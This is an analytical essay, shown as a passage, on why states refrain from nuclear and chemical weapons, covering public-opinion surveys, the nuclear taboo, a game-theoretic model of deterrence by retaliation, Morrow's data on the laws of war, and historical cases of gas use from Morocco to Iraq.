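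Goddard and Larkin report that Sagan and Valentino, working with Janina Dill, later extended the experiments to Britain, France and Israel and found similar attitudes. Respondents preferred conventional weapons when all else was equal, and their support for a nuclear strike fell as civilian deaths rose, whereas in the Iran survey it had barely fallen.

Schwartz (2024) studied how people react when a foreign government uses nuclear weapons. He begins with NSC 68, a 1950 American planning document, which predicted that nuclear war would raise proportionately more doubts in Western Europe than in the United States. In his surveys in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use, and support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the attack. None of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons.

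Two other studies found more restraint. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco asked Russians about a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area, and Goddard and Larkin report that respondents would not support even that. Since nobody would have died, this suggests an objection to the weapon itself. Carpenter and Montgomery reran an earlier American experiment with added material on ethics and international law, and found that norms against targeting civilians significantly reduced support. Public opinion therefore seems to depend a good deal on what people have just been asked to think about.

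*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) supports this reading. In the autumn of 2024, the researchers put the Iran scenario to 2,957 American adults, recruiting equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats from a paid online panel. They varied the expected American losses in a ground war from 100 to 40,000, and one version did not mention losses. Each respondent first chose between the ground war and a single nuclear strike, which would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. Later, respondents chose again among the ground war and both strikes.

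People who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of them as more American soldiers were at risk, and even 100 expected deaths produced significant support for the larger strike. The researchers also found that people appalled by the smaller strike may come to accept it as a lesser evil once they see it beside the larger one. A strike that cut American losses from 8,000 to none won more support than one that cut them from 20,000 to 12,000, although both saved 8,000 lives. Neither a firm taboo nor a simple count of lives saved would explain that difference.

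Support was also higher among people with punitive attitudes on other subjects, such as the death penalty. About 68 percent of the Republicans in the sample scored high on punitiveness, compared with 8 percent of the Democrats.

### Are publics a guide to leaders?

Critics reply that the public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), a blog post about an early version of the first survey, noted that virtually nobody in either party in Washington had talked seriously about a preventive nuclear attack on Iran. Fifty years earlier, some policymakers had thought preventive nuclear war was a good option. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the surveys use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. Respondents who approve of a strike in an invented news story have not heard from generals, allies or opponents, and will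 not live with the result.

Wargames, in which players act out government decisions in an imagined crisis, come somewhat closer to real decisions than surveys do. Reid Pauly studied records of Cold War games and found that their elite American players were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the surveys would suggest. These players were also much more like the people who would advise a president than survey respondents are. According to Goddard and Larkin's summary, the players worried both about retaliation and about looking like warmongers. Because their reasons were mixed, their reluctance supports Paul's account at least as well as Tannenwald's.

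In Tannenwald's account, Eisenhower, Dulles and Nixon held back because they expected outrage from others, so the surveys do bear on leaders' decisions. If the surveys are right, a president who believed a strike would save American soldiers might find most voters behind him, and Schwartz's results suggest that some foreign publics might be less hostile than NSC 68 predicted. Leaders who overestimate public revulsion will still be restrained by it until they test it, but this restraint could weaken quickly if a president came to believe the polls.

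### Reasons that pull apart

Goddard and Larkin think the debate between "rationalist" and "normative" explanations is too crude, because each label covers separate reasons for restraint. On the rationalist side, one leader may hold back because nuclear war would be unbearably destructive, and another because he believes the enemy would retaliate. A threat can be terrible without being believable, as critics complained of Eisenhower's policy of massive retaliation, which seemed to leave a choice between surrender and suicide.

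Some people object to nuclear weapons as such, and others object to killing civilians. The two objections have nearly always led to the same conclusion, because large nuclear weapons kill civilians in enormous numbers. But someone whose concern is for civilians may object less to a more accurate weapon with a smaller yield, while someone who objects to any nuclear explosion will object just as much. The Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, has a yield of 300 kilotons and typically lands within 120 to 200 metres of its target. The newer B61-12 bomb can be set as low as 0.3 kilotons and may land within five metres. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that a strike on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with Minuteman missiles, but perhaps as few as 700 with precise weapons. They caution that fire and radiation are unpredictable.

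Goddard and Larkin also object that survey researchers treat a norm as a fixed rule that either holds or fails, when people constantly argue about which moral rule applies. These arguments can weaken a taboo as well as support it. Some respondents justify nuclear use by appealing to self-defence. Goddard's *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (2025) describes how the rule that nuclear use is always unacceptable could be challenged by the claim that a small, precise nuclear strike would kill fewer people than conventional fighting. Accurate drones helped governments make a similar case for targeted killing, despite an existing norm against assassination.

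This criticism is sound, and it changes how we should read the surveys. When 60 percent of Americans approve of a strike that saves 20,000 soldiers, some of them may have no moral objection to nuclear weapons, while others may object but feel a stronger duty to their own troops. The percentage doesn't separate these groups, but the second would be easier to persuade to oppose the strike, by finding another way to protect the soldiers.

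### What fear of retaliation leaves unexplained

Fear of retaliation cannot explain Eisenhower's situation in 1953. He wanted the freedom to use nuclear weapons, had plenty of them and was not much afraid of Soviet retaliation, yet he and Dulles agreed that something constrained them. Fear of retaliation also does not easily explain why the planners rejected Cohen's designs. If they had feared only destruction and the enemy's response to it, they should have been less opposed to a weapon with conventional effects.

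Calculation could also explain the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Two enemies who want to limit a war need a limit they can both recognize, and "no nuclear weapons" is easier to recognize than any particular size of bomb. Tannenwald replies that people had to create that line before anyone could use it. Dulles spent years trying to persuade Americans and their allies that the distinction was false. Anti-nuclear campaigners, states without nuclear weapons and the United Nations kept insisting on it, and they prevailed against the declared wishes of the world's most powerful state. The nuclear stalemate between the superpowers reinforced the taboo only in the 1960s, after it had begun to form.

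The evidence that stigma can restrain a state by itself is much thinner. None of the four wars offers a clear case of a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons, had a strong military reason to do so, and held back only because it was wrong or would look wrong. Tannenwald claims only that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation and that it made nuclear use less likely. She warns that the United States may be an easy case, because its leaders answer to voters and like to think of their country as humane. She adds that a government such as Pakistan's may respect the taboo only because others hold it.

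Even officials who strongly felt the taboo set limits to it. Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War, wrote that he would never have taken part in an order to strike first, except possibly in response to a massive Soviet attack on Western Europe. In 1996 the World Court found the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. Vietnam and Kuwait mattered to the United States, but its survival did not depend on either.

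## How does fear of retaliation keep a prohibition in force?

Fear of retaliation can keep a weapon out of a war even when nobody has a moral objection to it. Gas may help an army break through the enemy's line if only that army uses it, but if both armies do, the advantage mostly cancels out and all the soldiers have to fight in masks. An army that expects gas in return may therefore decide not to start, which is a common explanation for why the European armies of the Second World War left their gas in storage. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how strong that expectation has to be to deter an army.

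### When restraint pays

In a simple model, two armies fight in a series of rounds and choose in each round whether to keep or break a rule against gas. An army gets T if it breaks the rule while the enemy keeps it, R if both keep it, and P if both break it. It does worst if it keeps the rule while the enemy breaks it, so it would rather retaliate than put up with gas attacks. When T is larger than R and R is larger than P, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the armies fought only one round, each would do better by using gas whatever the other did, so both would use it and get P.

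Repetition changes the calculation, because a breach today can cost the violator tomorrow. Suppose each army keeps the rule until the other breaks it, and then uses gas in every later round. An army that is thinking of going first can reason as follows:

1. In this round it would gain T − R.
2. In every later round it would lose R − P, because mutual violation replaces mutual restraint.
3. Later rounds count for less than this one. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the army puts on the next round. The round after that has weight d², and so on, and all these weights add up to d/(1 − d).

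Restraint holds if the gain is no larger than the weighted loss:

T − R ≤ (R − P) × d/(1 − d)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and collecting the terms in d gives the condition in its usual form:

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the army gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round, so the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At that value of d, the weights on later rounds add up to 1, and the total later loss equals the gain. If d is 0.8, the weights add up to 4, and the total later loss of 8 outweighs the gain of 2.

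The weight d depends partly on patience. It also falls when the war will probably end soon, because there may be no next round, and when the victim takes a long time to discover the breach.

P is the violator's payoff after the enemy has retaliated, so it depends on what the enemy can do. In the table, T stays at 5 and R at 3 while the retaliation gets progressively weaker.

| Violator's payoff after retaliation | Weight d needed for restraint |
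|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 (no worse than mutual restraint) | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |

Since d is always below 1, no army can meet the condition in the last two rows, however patient it is. If the enemy has no gas and no other effective reply, the violator gets T in every round and never has a reason to stop. The theory therefore predicts that fear of retaliation will not protect enemies who cannot retaliate. The legal scholar Eric Posner likewise writes in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy* that a state may break the law if it gains from doing so even when the enemy breaks it too.

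The condition also has to hold for both armies, each with its own payoffs. The political scientist James Morrow (2009), in *Modeling Minutia*, separates three situations. If neither side would gain from a violation, they need no agreement. If only one would gain, it will probably break any agreement they make. The threat of retaliation matters most when both would gain from their own violations but lose more from the enemy's.

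Meeting the condition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Mutual violation is also always stable, because an army that expects its enemy to use gas does better by using gas too. Each army needs some way of knowing whether to expect restraint or violation from the other.

### How the Geneva Protocol allowed for retaliation

Many governments that joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925 made their promise depend on the enemy's conduct. France attached a reservation when it ratified in May 1926, according to the research organization NTI. The Soviet Union did the same in 1928 and Britain in 1930, according to the list of parties reproduced by ProCon. The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) quotes the typical wording, under which a government considered itself bound only towards states that had also joined, and no longer bound towards any state whose forces, or whose allies'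 forces, broke the rule.

Those two conditions match a distinction in *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009). Obligational reciprocity limits a rule to wars between parties that have made the same commitment. Observational reciprocity lets a party suspend the rule when the enemy breaks it, as the repeated game requires. The words about allies broadened the threat. If a minor ally of Germany had used gas, Britain would have been legally free to use it on German troops. Strong states therefore had a reason to control their weaker partners, but one small army could also have released everyone from the prohibition by using gas.

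In NTI's assessment, the Geneva Protocol became an agreement not to use chemical or biological weapons first, because states attached reservations to it and it bound parties only toward one another. It had no verification system. Such a promise works only if both sides keep gas in storage, which the Protocol allowed. The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975, when it reserved a right to retaliate with chemical weapons but not biological ones.

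The conventions of 1972 and 1993 dropped the condition. Their parties promise "never under any circumstances" to do what the treaties forbid, even if an enemy breaks them first. Most parties to the Geneva Protocol have since withdrawn their reservations, according to The Trench. Honduras and Andorra, which joined in 2025 and 2026, made none, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous* entry. A state that has destroyed its gas could not retaliate in kind for some time anyway. Fear of retaliation with gas could therefore help enforce the 1925 Geneva Protocol, but the Chemical Weapons Convention has to rely much more on inspections, sanctions and the threat of conventional force.

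### What happened in twentieth-century wars

Morrow tested the theory on twentieth-century interstate wars fought between the Boxer Rebellion and the 1991 Gulf War. He presented the results in draft chapters for New York University's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009) and later published a revised version as the book *Order within Anarchy*. The figures here come from the draft.

Morrow divided each war into pairs of opposing states and examined how each state treated the other in nine areas: aerial bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners, declarations of war, and the wounded. One case is French treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. He left out pairs that never fought, such as the United States and Bulgaria in that war, and merged armies that served under a single command.

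He and his assistants scored how serious and how frequent the violations were, and combined the scores into four levels of compliance. "Full compliance" means no reported violations, "high compliance" means minor violations or infrequent major ones, "low compliance" means frequent major ones, and "noncompliance" means the army more or less ignored the rule. When they had no evidence about prisoners, civilians or the wounded, they assumed some violations, because even the best-disciplined armies commit a few. For gas and germs, they assumed full compliance if the specialist histories mentioned no violations.

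Of the 947 cases that did not rest on the first kind of assumption, 41 percent showed full compliance, 32 percent high, 21 percent low, and 6 percent noncompliance. The two sides in a war tended to behave alike, and their records differed by more than one level in only 76 of 1,066 cases. This alone does not prove retaliation, since a bitter war may make both armies behave worse. But the pattern remained when Morrow controlled for the subject, the intensity of the fighting and several other influences. When both states had ratified the relevant treaty, a state's own record worsened by about one level if its enemy went from full compliance to noncompliance.

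Joint ratification made these responses stronger. When both sides had ratified, democracies responded 26 percent more strongly, and other states 43 percent more strongly, than in wars where neither side had. Compared with wars in which only the responding state had ratified, the responses were 162 and 117 percent stronger, respectively. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow also found that a state's own ratification was associated with better conduct only if the state was a democracy. In the draft, he adds that democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of all. He takes this as evidence against moral restraint, since a democracy guided by its values should not need a treaty. However, about a third of the effect came from aerial bombing, which democracies carried out on a huge scale and no treaty in force restricted.

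Bombing also distorts one of Morrow's simpler comparisons. On the four subjects that commanders control most closely (chemical and biological weapons, ceasefires, conduct at sea and bombing), both sides complied fully in 57 percent of pairs where both had ratified and 37 percent of pairs where neither had. All 80 bombing pairs fall into the second group because there was no bombing treaty to ratify. Morrow's tables imply that without the bombing pairs, both sides complied fully in 24 of the remaining 39, or 62 percent. The simple comparison is therefore poor evidence that ratification deters violations, though his main estimates avoid this problem by allowing for differences between subjects.

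Chemical and biological weapons had the best compliance record of any subject. In 79 of 102 pairs, neither side used them. Morrow thinks commanders' control over the weapons explains much of this. A soldier can shoot a prisoner on his own initiative, but he cannot use gas unless his commanders issue it, so the enemy can be fairly sure that a gas attack was deliberate. Treatment of civilians, where every armed soldier can commit a violation, had the worst record. The record on gas is probably less impressive than it looks, because the study assumed that every state could have acquired chemical weapons and so counted countries that never considered them as having complied.

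Both sides used chemical or biological weapons in only nine of the 23 pairs in which either side used them. In the other 14, the victim did not retaliate in kind. Those cases fit the theory if the victims had no means of retaliating in kind, but they count against it if the violators had good reason to expect such retaliation.

The timing of violations supports the theory in part. States that broke a rule tended to do so early in a war. Morrow estimates that the daily risk of a first violation fell by more than a third in the first ten days and by more than half within a month. He argues that a government that expects to gain from a breach even after retaliation has no reason to wait. Once one side had committed a violation, there was about a five in six chance that the other would commit one within five days. He cannot show that these second violations were acts of retaliation, or how large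 they were. A reply in kind takes longer if the victim has to build the weapon first. After the chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915, Britain needed five months to prepare its own gas attack at Loos.

The theory explains violations late in a war less well. It predicts that a side close to victory should be the one to break the rules, because it has little retaliation left to fear. Morrow found nine cases in which a state was the first to commit serious violations after more than a year of fighting, and that state was not clearly winning in any of them.

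None of this shows how often fear of retaliation kept a rule in force. Morrow acknowledges that when deterrence works, neither side violates the rule, so the data look the same as they would if neither had wanted to violate it.

### What a treaty adds to the threat

When two armies could settle into either mutual restraint or mutual violation, the outcome depends heavily on what each expects of the other. Morrow argues that treaties support reciprocity mainly by creating a shared expectation, which he calls a common conjecture. When both states have publicly ratified a rule, each knows that the other has accepted it and is likely to answer a breach. Ratification also helps identify states that do not intend to comply, since a government planning to break a rule has some reason not to join.

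A treaty also defines what counts as a breach. The Geneva Protocol covers gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", in the text reproduced by NTI, which closed the loophole that Germany had used at Ypres. Without an agreed definition, the victim may see an attack as a breach while the attacker sees it as lawful and any retaliation as the first offence.

This argument is plausible, but Morrow offers little evidence for it. When both states had ratified the relevant treaty, they responded about as strongly to legally doubtful violations as to clear ones. But he had only ten such doubtful cases, none of them serious, so the test had little chance of finding a difference. When at least one state had not ratified, clear violations did produce stronger responses than doubtful ones.

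In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the published book, the legal scholar Adam Chilton thinks the clearest illustration of the argument is Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War. About 4 percent of western prisoners in German camps died, compared with 57 percent of Soviet ones. Germany and the western powers had ratified the relevant treaties, but the Soviet Union had not. The contrast is useful because it compares the same army's conduct in the same war. But Nazi leaders regarded Slavs as inferior and planned a war of extermination in the east, so they might have starved Soviet prisoners even if the Soviet Union had ratified the treaties. The Soviet Union also held German prisoners and could retaliate against them, but this did not protect Soviet prisoners.

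Chilton doubts that states will learn as much from ratification in future. Almost every state has now joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949, so membership no longer separates governments that mean to comply from those that don't. If Morrow is right, Chilton adds, it is a mistake to push reluctant states into ratifying new treaties, because their ratification would then reveal less about their intentions. Campaigners who want a rapid cascade of signatures, however, have an incentive to push those states to ratify.

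### Accidents and spirals

In the repeated game, each side can see what the other did and whether it was deliberate. In war this is often untrue. Gunners may shell a hospital because they cannot see its flag, and the people inside rarely believe it was an accident. If each round carries a 5 percent chance that an accident looks like a breach, the chance of getting through twenty rounds without one is about 36 percent. If each side responds to the first apparent breach by abandoning the rule for good, restraint will probably collapse even though neither side wanted it to.

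A more forgiving policy avoids this but reduces the penalty for cheating. According to Morrow, an army that replies too strongly may start a spiral of retaliation, because the enemy may treat the reply as a new violation, while an army that does not reply gives the enemy little reason to discipline its own soldiers. He found that armies responded to violations by individual soldiers at least as strongly as to violations that a government had ordered, so an enemy can face retaliation even when its government did not choose to break the rule.

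Some of what looks like retaliation is self-protection. Soldiers who expect the enemy to fake a surrender may shoot men with their hands up, even if no one has deceived them before. Similarly, an army that expects a gas attack has a reason to use its own gas first, so fear of the enemy's weapon could cause a breach of the prohibition.

### Replies of another kind

An enemy need not retaliate with the same weapon. It could bomb cities, punish captured commanders or refuse to make peace, and all these possibilities affect how the violator fares. Morrow tested whether states answer a violation on one subject with a violation on another, such as killing prisoners because the enemy had bombed civilians. Of 28 possible links between the two sides' conduct on different subjects, five were statistically significant at a loose standard, when about three would be expected by chance, and two of the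 five were in the opposite direction to the one expected if states retaliated this way. States mostly seem to retaliate on the same subject as the violation. But his test covers only violations of the laws of war, and an enemy can also retaliate lawfully.

Iraq did not use gas against coalition troops in 1991. Saddam Hussein may have believed American hints of a chemical or nuclear reply, which were a bluff, and he also had reason to fear that the coalition would march on Baghdad. If either fear restrained him, the threat of retaliation can protect troops even when their own side will not use gas.

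Counting every kind of retaliation makes the theory more realistic but much harder to test. If a state without gas is not attacked with it, a defender of the theory can always point to something else the attacker might have feared. We can disprove the theory only if we judge how a state could retaliate before looking at whether it was attacked with gas.

In Morrow's data, relative power had little effect on how often states broke the rules. But overall strength is a poor guide to whether a state can retaliate against a particular violation. In August 1914 Germany had one of the world's strongest armies, but the British navy had shut the German fleet in harbour, so France had little to fear for its own merchant ships when it seized German ones. Morrow also examined seventeen cases in which a state began serious violations early although his statistical model did not predict them. In at least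 eleven, he judged that the breach favoured the violator even if the victim retaliated. The repeated-game condition predicts this pattern, though Morrow made his judgement knowing how the cases had turned out.

### When the law forbids retaliation

For many rules, the retaliation that the theory depends on is now illegal. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 require governments to respect them "in all circumstances" and forbid reprisals against prisoners, the wounded and other people they protect. The reformers had a strong moral argument, because a reprisal usually punishes someone who had nothing to do with the original crime, and each side can excuse its cruelty by saying that the other began it.

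If states obeyed these rules completely, a would-be violator would have less to fear, but Morrow's data suggest that states often disobey them. He found only seven cases in which a side chose not to answer frequent major violations that it could have answered, and most of these concerned enemy wounded. Compliance was also worst where only one side had ratified, which casts doubt on the idea that one side's good example will improve the other's conduct. However, his data end in 1991 and cover only wars between states, and Chilton points out that most wars since then have been within states.

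Bryan Peeler's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (Lieber Institute at West Point, 2025) argues that governments still think in terms of reciprocity, whatever the law requires. When states extended the Geneva rules in 1977, the United States and Britain objected to giving irregular fighters prisoner-of-war status because such fighters might not treat their own captives the same way. After 2001, both sides of an American debate over detainees assumed that reciprocity mattered. Some officials said humane treatment would strengthen their country's claims if its own soldiers were captured, while others replied that terrorists would never reciprocate.

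Peeler uses the political scientist Robert Keohane's distinction between two kinds of reciprocity. Specific reciprocity is a direct exchange in which one side complies because the other does. Diffuse reciprocity is a looser expectation that others, who may include allies and the wider world as well as the enemy, will reward good conduct over time. Peeler thinks the reformers rejected specific reciprocity but still needed the diffuse kind.

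His examples are good evidence that governments still expect fair treatment in return, but weaker evidence that they fear retaliation, because diffuse reciprocity covers much more than that fear. For example, a government that treats prisoners well to impress its allies would have the same reason to do so if the enemy held none of its soldiers.

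## Are prohibitions broken against enemies who cannot retaliate in kind?

After the First World War, nearly every army that used gas on a large scale used it on people who had none, as the repeated-game condition predicts. But few of the victims had gas masks or powerful allies either, and the attackers often regarded them as uncivilized. To find out which of these factors mattered, we need cases in which only some of them were present.

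### The colonial exception

In 1888 the British army adopted a rifle that fired a narrower bullet than the old one. Soldiers on India's north-west frontier later complained that the bullet passed straight through tribesmen, who kept charging. The army responded with a bullet with an exposed tip, which spread on impact and tore a much larger wound. People called it the dum-dum, after the arsenal near Calcutta that made an early version. British troops fired expanding bullets on the frontier and in Sudan in 1898.

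When governments met at The Hague the next year, the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, defended the bullet as necessary against "savage races". A Russian delegate, Arthur Raffalovich, replied that such ideas were contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age. Only Britain and the United States voted against a ban. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that on 27 June 1899 the Irish politician John Dillon asked in the House of Commons whether Ardagh had spoken for the government.

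Some opponents of the bullet shared Ardagh's premise. The German surgeon Friedrich von Esmarch, who urged the delegates to ban it, thought the bullet perhaps excusable in wars with "fanatical barbarians" but deplorable in European ones. The International Peace Conference's *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily* (1899) allowed for this distinction, because its ban applied only in a war between two or more of the states that had accepted it. Britain had insisted on a similar limit in the 1868 ban on exploding bullets. Colonized peoples had no way of joining the treaty, so a clause that resembled ordinary reciprocity in practice excluded them.

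British correspondence from the time suggests that Ardagh's argument was partly a cover. Britain relied on technology to make up for its small army and wanted to keep the bullet for a possible war in Europe. If so, his speech is weak evidence of why Britain wanted the weapon and better evidence of what he thought other Europeans would accept, although he misjudged them.

Britain went to war with the Boer republics in South Africa that October and withdrew its expanding ammunition from the campaign, partly because the bullets had proved unreliable. No treaty required this, since Britain did not join the declaration until 1907. The Boers were of European descent and had plenty of soft-nosed hunting ammunition with which to retaliate, and both facts could have encouraged British restraint.

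### Gas after 1918

The table lists the main uses of gas against enemies who had little or none of their own. Most of the casualty figures are rough estimates.

| Attacker and victims | Years | Scale | Treaty position | Victims' own gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain against the Rif people of Morocco | 1921–27 | Shells and air-dropped bombs over several years; casualties unknown | No treaty in force covered the war | None to speak of |
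| Italy against Ethiopia | 1935–36 | Several hundred tonnes, mostly mustard gas; at least thousands of casualties | Both had joined the Geneva Protocol | None |
| Japan against China | 1937–45 | 876 attacks by late 1941, by China's count | Japan had joined the 1899 declaration on gas shells, but had only signed the Geneva Protocol | Very little |
| Egypt against Yemeni royalists | 1963–67 | Perhaps 1,500 deaths | Egypt had joined the Geneva Protocol; Yemen had not | None |
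| Iraq against Iran | 1983–88 | Tens of thousands of casualties | Both had joined the Geneva Protocol | None at first, little later |
| Iraq against its Kurdish citizens | 1987–88 | Up to 5,000 deaths in the town of Halabja alone | The Protocol did not clearly cover a government's own citizens | None |

Treaty obligations seem to have affected the attackers' statements much more than their actions. Italy and Iraq used gas against fellow parties to the Geneva Protocol, and Spain used it where no rule applied.

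In Morocco, the documents suggest that Spain's motives for using gas included revenge as well as calculation. Rif fighters destroyed a Spanish army at Annual in July 1921. The next month Spain's high commissioner, Dámaso Berenguer, told his government that he had always resisted using gas on the local people, but that after what they had done he would use it with "true joy". In that remark he did not consider how the enemy might respond, though he might have had to if they had gas of their own.

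Mussolini's telegrams to his commanders in Ethiopia authorized gas as a last resort in October 1935 and on any scale by the end of December, when the Ethiopians were counter-attacking. Italian officials at first denied the attacks, then defended them as reprisals for Ethiopian soldiers killing captured airmen and firing expanding bullets. In 1941, British-led forces drove Italy out of Ethiopia. Mussolini was still in power and Italy still had gas, but its troops did not use it on the British, who could have retaliated against Italian cities.

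### Japan's two policies

Japan provides a fuller comparison of this kind, because one army used gas on one enemy for years while withholding it from others.

*Documents on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*, by the historian Bob Tadashi Wakabayashi, reproduces an American intelligence file from November 1941 and compares it with Japanese records found later. American officers could not check the Chinese figure of 876 gas attacks, but they considered a few cases certain. In July 1938 a British doctor, H. Talbot, examined nineteen Chinese soldiers from the fighting at Matang on the Yangtze. Six were very seriously ill, and he expected five of them to die. Four others had died before he could see them.

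Japanese army records suggest that the first gas attacks, in 1937, were tests, partly to gain experience for an expected war with the Soviet Union. According to Wakabayashi, many field commanders resisted using gas because they thought it demeaning and feared that their troops would come to depend on it. By the spring of 1938, Chinese resistance had become so fierce that the Japanese used gas routinely. In October 1941, Chinese troops broke through the Japanese positions around Ichang, and the defenders escaped defeat only by firing gas shells at the last minute.

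The best evidence on why Japan did not use gas against its Western enemies comes from the *Intelligence Report on Japanese Chemical Warfare* (1946), which the Office of the Chief Chemical Officer at the US Army's headquarters in Tokyo compiled from interviews and surviving documents. When Japan attacked the Western powers in December 1941, the army ordered its field commanders not to use gas on them. The chief of the army general staff could authorize gas in China, but most of the officers interviewed believed that only the emperor could have authorized it against the West, because the West could retaliate against Japan itself.

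Early in the war Japan was winning and had no need of gas, so its restraint shows little. In 1944 that changed. American forces were closing in, and the general staff wanted to use gas, especially in the Mariana Islands. Hideki Tojo, then prime minister and war minister, claimed that he forbade it for three reasons:

- Japan had obligations under international law and treaties.
- Its factories could never match American production of gas.
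- Its crowded cities were exposed to retaliation from the air.

The legal reason cannot explain why Japan used gas against China but not against the United States. Japan's legal commitments were no weaker when the victims were Chinese, and the United States, like Japan, had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. The other two reasons both concern retaliation, and China could not have produced much gas or bombed Tokyo with it.

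The Americans who questioned Tojo considered him generally reliable, but they warned that witnesses feared prosecution and that officials had burned most of the records. The testimony about China was poor. Every officer denied using gases designed to cause serious casualties and admitted only to tear gas and sneezing gas, which they claimed were not poison gases because nobody died or suffered permanent injury. But a captured Japanese manual described Chinese soldiers suffocating from these gases, and Wakabayashi cites a May 1939 directive that ordered units to use a material whose code name covered mustard gas and lewisite, a similar blistering agent.

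Tojo's account of the West is more credible. He expected a trial, so he had reason to stress his respect for the law but little to gain from adding that he had been afraid. Japan's actions also fit his account. In the summer of 1944 the army recalled gas munitions from its front-line troops because it worried that Germany might start a gas war or that a desperate unit might provoke one. According to the Office of the Chief Chemical Officer, Japan was even prepared to ignore small local gas attacks by the Allies. *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), a blog post, describes a similar contrast before the Pacific war. Emperor Hirohito approved gas for the army in southern China in July 1940, but a year later the army's chief of staff forbade it when troops moved into southern French Indochina. The post attributes the ban to fear of Western retaliation, but this is an inference.

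In June 1942 President Roosevelt tried to protect China by warning that the United States would treat further gas attacks on the Chinese as attacks on itself and reply in kind. Japan nevertheless continued its policy of using irritant gases in China until at least late 1944, and the United States never carried out the threat. Wakabayashi notes that the Allies ignored detailed evidence of gas attacks that China's ambassador in London presented to them in July 1942.

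Churchill made a similar promise to the Soviet Union in May 1942, and Germany did not use gas in battle on the eastern front. The Soviet Union had gas of its own, so we cannot tell how much the promise added. But it was easier to believe than Roosevelt's, because British bombers were already attacking German cities, while Allied governments had known about Japan's gas attacks for years and done nothing.

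### Iraq in the 1980s and in 1991

Iraq began using mustard gas on Iranian troops in 1983 and soon added nerve agents, mainly to stop massed infantry attacks. In March 1984, United Nations investigators confirmed the use of both. Iran could not retaliate in kind, and the gas was effective because many Iranian soldiers had poor protective equipment or none. Iran later started a chemical programme, but its small ability to retaliate did not deter Iraq, which was far better supplied. Iraq used more gas as the war went on, and by 1988 it was using gas to support its own offensives.

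In 1991 Iraq still had large stocks of gas but did not use them on the American-led coalition. It also fired about forty missiles at Israel, all with conventional warheads, although it had chemical ones. In April 1990 Saddam Hussein had threatened to burn half of Israel with chemical weapons if it attacked Iraq. In recordings from January 1991, captured after the 2003 invasion, he ordered commanders to have chemical and biological warheads ready but to keep them for an emergency. He told an FBI interviewer in 2004 that people would have called Iraq stupid for using such weapons.

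These records are consistent with Iraq fearing a chemical or nuclear reply, or a march on Baghdad, but they don't rule out other explanations. Gas would have achieved less against the coalition than it had against Iran, because coalition soldiers had good masks and suits and coalition airstrikes had disrupted Iraq's command and supply.

The aftermath of the war strengthens the first comparison. In March 1991, within days of the ceasefire, Shia Muslims in southern Iraq rose against the government. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons after 2003, concluded that Saddam's forces dropped bombs filled with the nerve agent sarin on the rebels. Saddam still had the same stocks, and his army was in even worse condition than before the war. His need for chemical weapons was now greater because the rebels threatened his rule directly. But the rebels could not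 retaliate with gas, and he had some reason to think the coalition would not intervene on their behalf.

The Japanese and Iraqi cases don't isolate the effect of retaliation, because the victims who could not retaliate in kind were also less able to protect themselves, and a weapon that kills more people is more tempting to use. The Marianas campaign comes closest. The Japanese general staff wanted to use gas there, and Tojo's reasons for forbidding it were mostly about what the Americans could do.

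### Outside the circle of "civilized" states

A rival explanation is that states never meant the prohibition to protect everyone. In this account, governments that thought civilized nations did not use gas on one another felt free to use it on outsiders. The history of the 1899 declarations and much of what the attackers said support this explanation. Spanish officers called the Rif fighters savages, and Italian propaganda emphasized slavery in Ethiopia, although Ethiopia had belonged to the League of Nations since 1923. In February 1984, an Iraqi military spokesman compared Iranian soldiers to harmful insects and boasted that Iraq had the insecticide.

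The two explanations predict the same thing for most of the cases in the table. Colonial powers looked down on peoples they could also attack at little risk, and contempt for an enemy grows easily when that enemy is weak. Four cases better distinguish the two explanations.

Egypt used gas in Yemen against royalists who were fellow Arabs and Muslims. Egyptian officers may have despised Yemeni tribesmen as backward, but race, religion and civilization did not divide the two sides as they divided Spain from the Rif. The royalists had no gas and hardly any medical services. Egypt did not use gas in its wars with Israel in 1967 and 1973, although it was officially at least as hostile to Israel as to the royalists.

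The Shia rebels of 1991 were Arabs and Iraqi citizens. Saddam's government treated them as traitors, so a broad definition of "outsiders" could include them. But if any enemy can count as an outsider once a government decides to attack, the theory no longer predicts anything.

Germany's war with the Soviet Union also helps separate the explanations, because Nazi leaders placed Slavs far outside the circle of civilized nations but Soviet troops could retaliate in kind. German armies did not use their gas weapons against them on a large scale. General disgust at gas cannot explain this restraint, because Germany was at the same time using gas to murder Jews in extermination camps, who had no means of retaliating in kind.

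Neither explanation fits the American war with Japan well. American propaganda often portrayed the Japanese as vermin, and by 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate, but the United States still did not use gas.

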